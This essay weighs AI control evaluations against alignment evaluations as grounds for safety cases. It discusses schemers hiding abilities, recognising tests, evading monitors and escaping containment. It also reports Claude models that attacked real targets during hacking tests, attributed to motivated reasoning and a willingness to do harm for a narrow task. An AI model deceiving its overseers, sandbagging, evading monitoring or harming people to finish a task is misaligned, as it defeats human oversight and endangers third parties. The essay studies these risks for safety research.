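An engineer can give a failure rate for a valve because thousands of similar valves have a record, but no such record exists for red teams that imitate schemers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases something to aspire to when it published guidelines for them in September 2026. The company said they were hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each advance in ability brings new kinds of complexity. If each new model behaves in new ways, experience with the previous one is a poor basis for estimating a probability.

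A company that needs 90% confidence can also adjust its guesses until they multiply to 90%, and outsiders will struggle to show that any single guess is wrong. And if Feakins and colleagues are right that safety comes mainly from decisions made throughout development, a calculation about test assumptions leaves out most of what makes a system safe.

Anthropic mostly uses words instead of numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls some outcomes "very unlikely" and others "somewhat likely". When incidents during hacking tests made Anthropic less certain of its position, it moved its overall rating from "very low" to "low". Words avoid false precision, but nobody can combine them. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 10%, so an argument with several such claims could be sound on one reading and useless on the other.

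Rough numbers are more useful for deciding what to work on than for deciding whether a system is safe. In the example above, raising one of the two weaker assumptions from 70% to 90% raises that argument from 49% to 63%, while raising one of the five stronger assumptions from 95% to 99% raises the other argument from 77% to only 81%. This comparison would hold even with fairly large errors in the guesses, but such errors would undermine a claim that an argument is 95% sound. Barrett and colleagues doubted that developers could reach the confidence in each component that such a claim requires.

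### Making the conclusions equal

A successful control evaluation of the coding agent might support the claim that this agent, doing this work behind these safeguards, will not cause a catastrophe over the next three months. Alignment testers usually want to show that the model is not disposed to act against its developers, whatever its job. That claim is much broader and needs more support, so to compare the methods fairly, evaluators would have to use both to support the same claim.

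If the alignment claim covers only the coding agent's present job, some of its assumptions become easier to meet. The testers need to cover only situations that arise in that job, not everything millions of strangers might ask for, and they can build their tests from the company's own records, much as OpenAI did when it replayed its staff's coding tasks. But the assumption that the model isn't pretending is just as hard to establish, because a scheming model has as much reason to hide in one job as in many.

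Now stretch the control claim instead. A company with 20 different deployments, each needing a new evaluation every three months, would rely on 80 control results a year. If each had a 99% chance of being sound and they were independent, the chance that all were sound would be

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45%

The 80 evaluations would not be independent. If they all relied on the same measurement of the model's abilities, one mistake in it could invalidate them all, and the true figure could be anywhere between 20% and 99%. The company would also have to pay for 80 evaluations, when one sound alignment result might be enough.

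Control results also become unobtainable once models are capable enough. Redwood Research expects that no one will be able to keep wildly superintelligent systems safe without relying on alignment or some other insight into how they work. Its methods depend on a fairly small gap in ability between the strongest model and the people and weaker models that check it.

An alignment result may have limits at that level too. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. They want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and propose that the first threshold focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.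 On this view, a good alignment result would not remove the need for something like control.

### Wentworth's objection

In 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that control research addresses a small part of the risk. It tries to stop the first AI systems capable of transforming research and the economy from scheming successfully, but Wentworth expects most of the danger to come from the far more capable systems built afterwards. He thinks developers will ask the early systems how to align the later ones, get answers that look right but are wrong, and go ahead believing the problem is solved. This could happen even if the early systems don't scheme.

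Wentworth's objection leaves the assumptions of a control evaluation alone and attacks the value of its conclusion. To see how much depends on the later danger, give early schemers a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and later systems a 50% chance if the early ones do not. The total risk is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Perfect control of the early systems would lower the total risk to 50%. Reducing the later risk by a fifth instead, from 50% to 40%, would lower the total to 46%, so a modest improvement in aligning later systems would reduce the total more than perfect control of the early ones. If the later risk were only 5%, the total would be 14.5%, and perfect control would remove about two thirds of it. These figures are invented, and the comparison depends on how large the later risk will be, which no evaluation of today's models can forecast.

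Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control reasonably well, but that they did not justify giving control less than about a fifth of safety research effort. He thinks that stopping early scheming models from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale is quite robustly good. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, and this would help with the problem Wentworth cares about if the early systems were scheming.

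He added that researchers had mostly studied how to prevent concentrated catastrophes because this was simpler for technical reasons. Evaluators can tell whether dummy data left the company's systems, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a year of safety research was subtly worse than it should have been. A control evaluation that tried to measure this would lose some of its advantage over alignment evaluations.

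The objection also counts against alignment evaluations that look only for scheming. Wentworth described a case in which somebody correctly concludes that an early system is not scheming and still gets bad research from it. Broader behavioural tests might catch flattery and models that misreport what they have done, but they would not catch an honest mistake that no human could recognise.

About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. If Shlegeris is right, a narrow control result is quite valuable even if it stops applying within months.

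### When one mistake undoes both

A company with good control and alignment results may hope that harm would require both to be wrong. A shared assumption makes it more likely that both are. Suppose the argument based on each result has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the arguments fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.25%. But if they share an assumption that has a 2% chance of being false, and their other failures are independent, that probability is about 2.1%, more than eight times as high. Halving the chance of each unshared failure would reduce it only to about 2.0%.

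Both lists clearly assume that nobody steals or alters the model. Less obviously, both may also depend on elicitation, the assumption that testers can bring out the model's full abilities. Control evaluators rely on it to measure how well the model can attack. Alignment testers rely on it too if they argue that a model cannot recognise tests, or cannot scheme without writing down its reasoning. Both are claims about ability, so a model that hid its abilities could make both arguments fail.

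Monitoring an agent's reasoning also has two uses. The company may read the reasoning to catch an attack as it happens, and alignment testers may read it to judge whether good behaviour is sincere. Both uses become less effective if the reasoning reveals less.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may understand both their tests and their monitoring better than researchers believe. If so, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of alignment, and the company has less reason to think that models cannot exploit gaps in its monitoring. A worst-case control evaluation would avoid much of the second problem because it assumes that the model knows the safeguards. The two lists of assumptions overlap most when a company relies on the model's ignorance in both its alignment argument and its control argument.

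A mistake about the test setting can also cause harm in two ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three break-ins the company disclosed in July. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, so the mistake that connected it to the internet also gave it a reason to treat real targets as part of the exercise.

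Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents the company knew of by the end of August to a failure of operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that containment and good behaviour can fail on the same occasion. They do not show a control result failing, because none of the exercises was a control evaluation and the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

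They also show how much can depend on checking a testable assumption. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, but missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### How developers combine the arguments

OpenAI's September guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. Some recommendations are meant to keep the evidence trustworthy. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels of recognition that would block further progress. OpenAI also wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training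 does not teach the model to evade the people who monitor it.

OpenAI recommends testing containment, after a safety analysis, with versions of the model saved during its training run. These versions are closer stand-ins for the model, but evaluators still have to assume that each one performs as well as it can.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies more on containment and monitoring while a model is still in training and its alignment is less certain. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape containment or contact agents they should be isolated from. The attempts at contact test part of the stateless-planning assumption, which failed in July.

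This order is partly unavoidable, because a model that can't access anything is of little use to customers. But OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment evidence as the model gains more opportunities to do harm. A strong result from the training stage can't make up for weak alignment evidence later, because the containment it tested is gone by then. The company keeps other protections in place and now monitors all internal use of models with tools.

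Anthropic's August report makes its case in eight claims, and how much it relies on alignment or control evidence depends on the kind of misalignment. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour across many situations. If they did, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could limit the harm. It therefore relies mainly on alignment evidence for this worst case. Balesni and colleagues' hypothetical company instead relied mainly on control, with alignment tests as support.

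Anthropic relies more on its safeguards when misalignment is known or appears only in particular circumstances. For reversible harm from internal use, it argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where the company is watching, and that the company would notice at least one and step in. If the company had a 40% chance of noticing each attempt, it would catch a model that made ten independent attempts 99.4% of the time. A patient schemer that made only one attempt would go unnoticed 60% of the time. So this argument about safeguards also depends on an assumption about what the model is inclined to do, which a worst-case control evaluation would not make.

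Both halves of the case depend on Anthropic's opening claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to defeat the oversight the company uses to evaluate and restrain them. Without that claim, the absence of serious misbehaviour in past records would be much weaker evidence of alignment, and the company would have less reason to expect to notice an attack. Anthropic had similarly judged that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to deceive the company was not great enough to invalidate the company's evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August argument before Anthropic's new access terms for independent evaluators applied to them, and they expect later reviews to be on different terms.

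In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred readers to the August report. That report described the situation on 15 July and dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds the later Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, so the rating also depends on the August argument applying to a newer and possibly more capable model.

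New alignment evidence supports that step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best results so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, though it says the testing "still has limits". These additions make the tests more like real use, but they do much less to support the assumption that the model isn't faking good behaviour, because a model that had become better at recognising tests could also have produced a record score.
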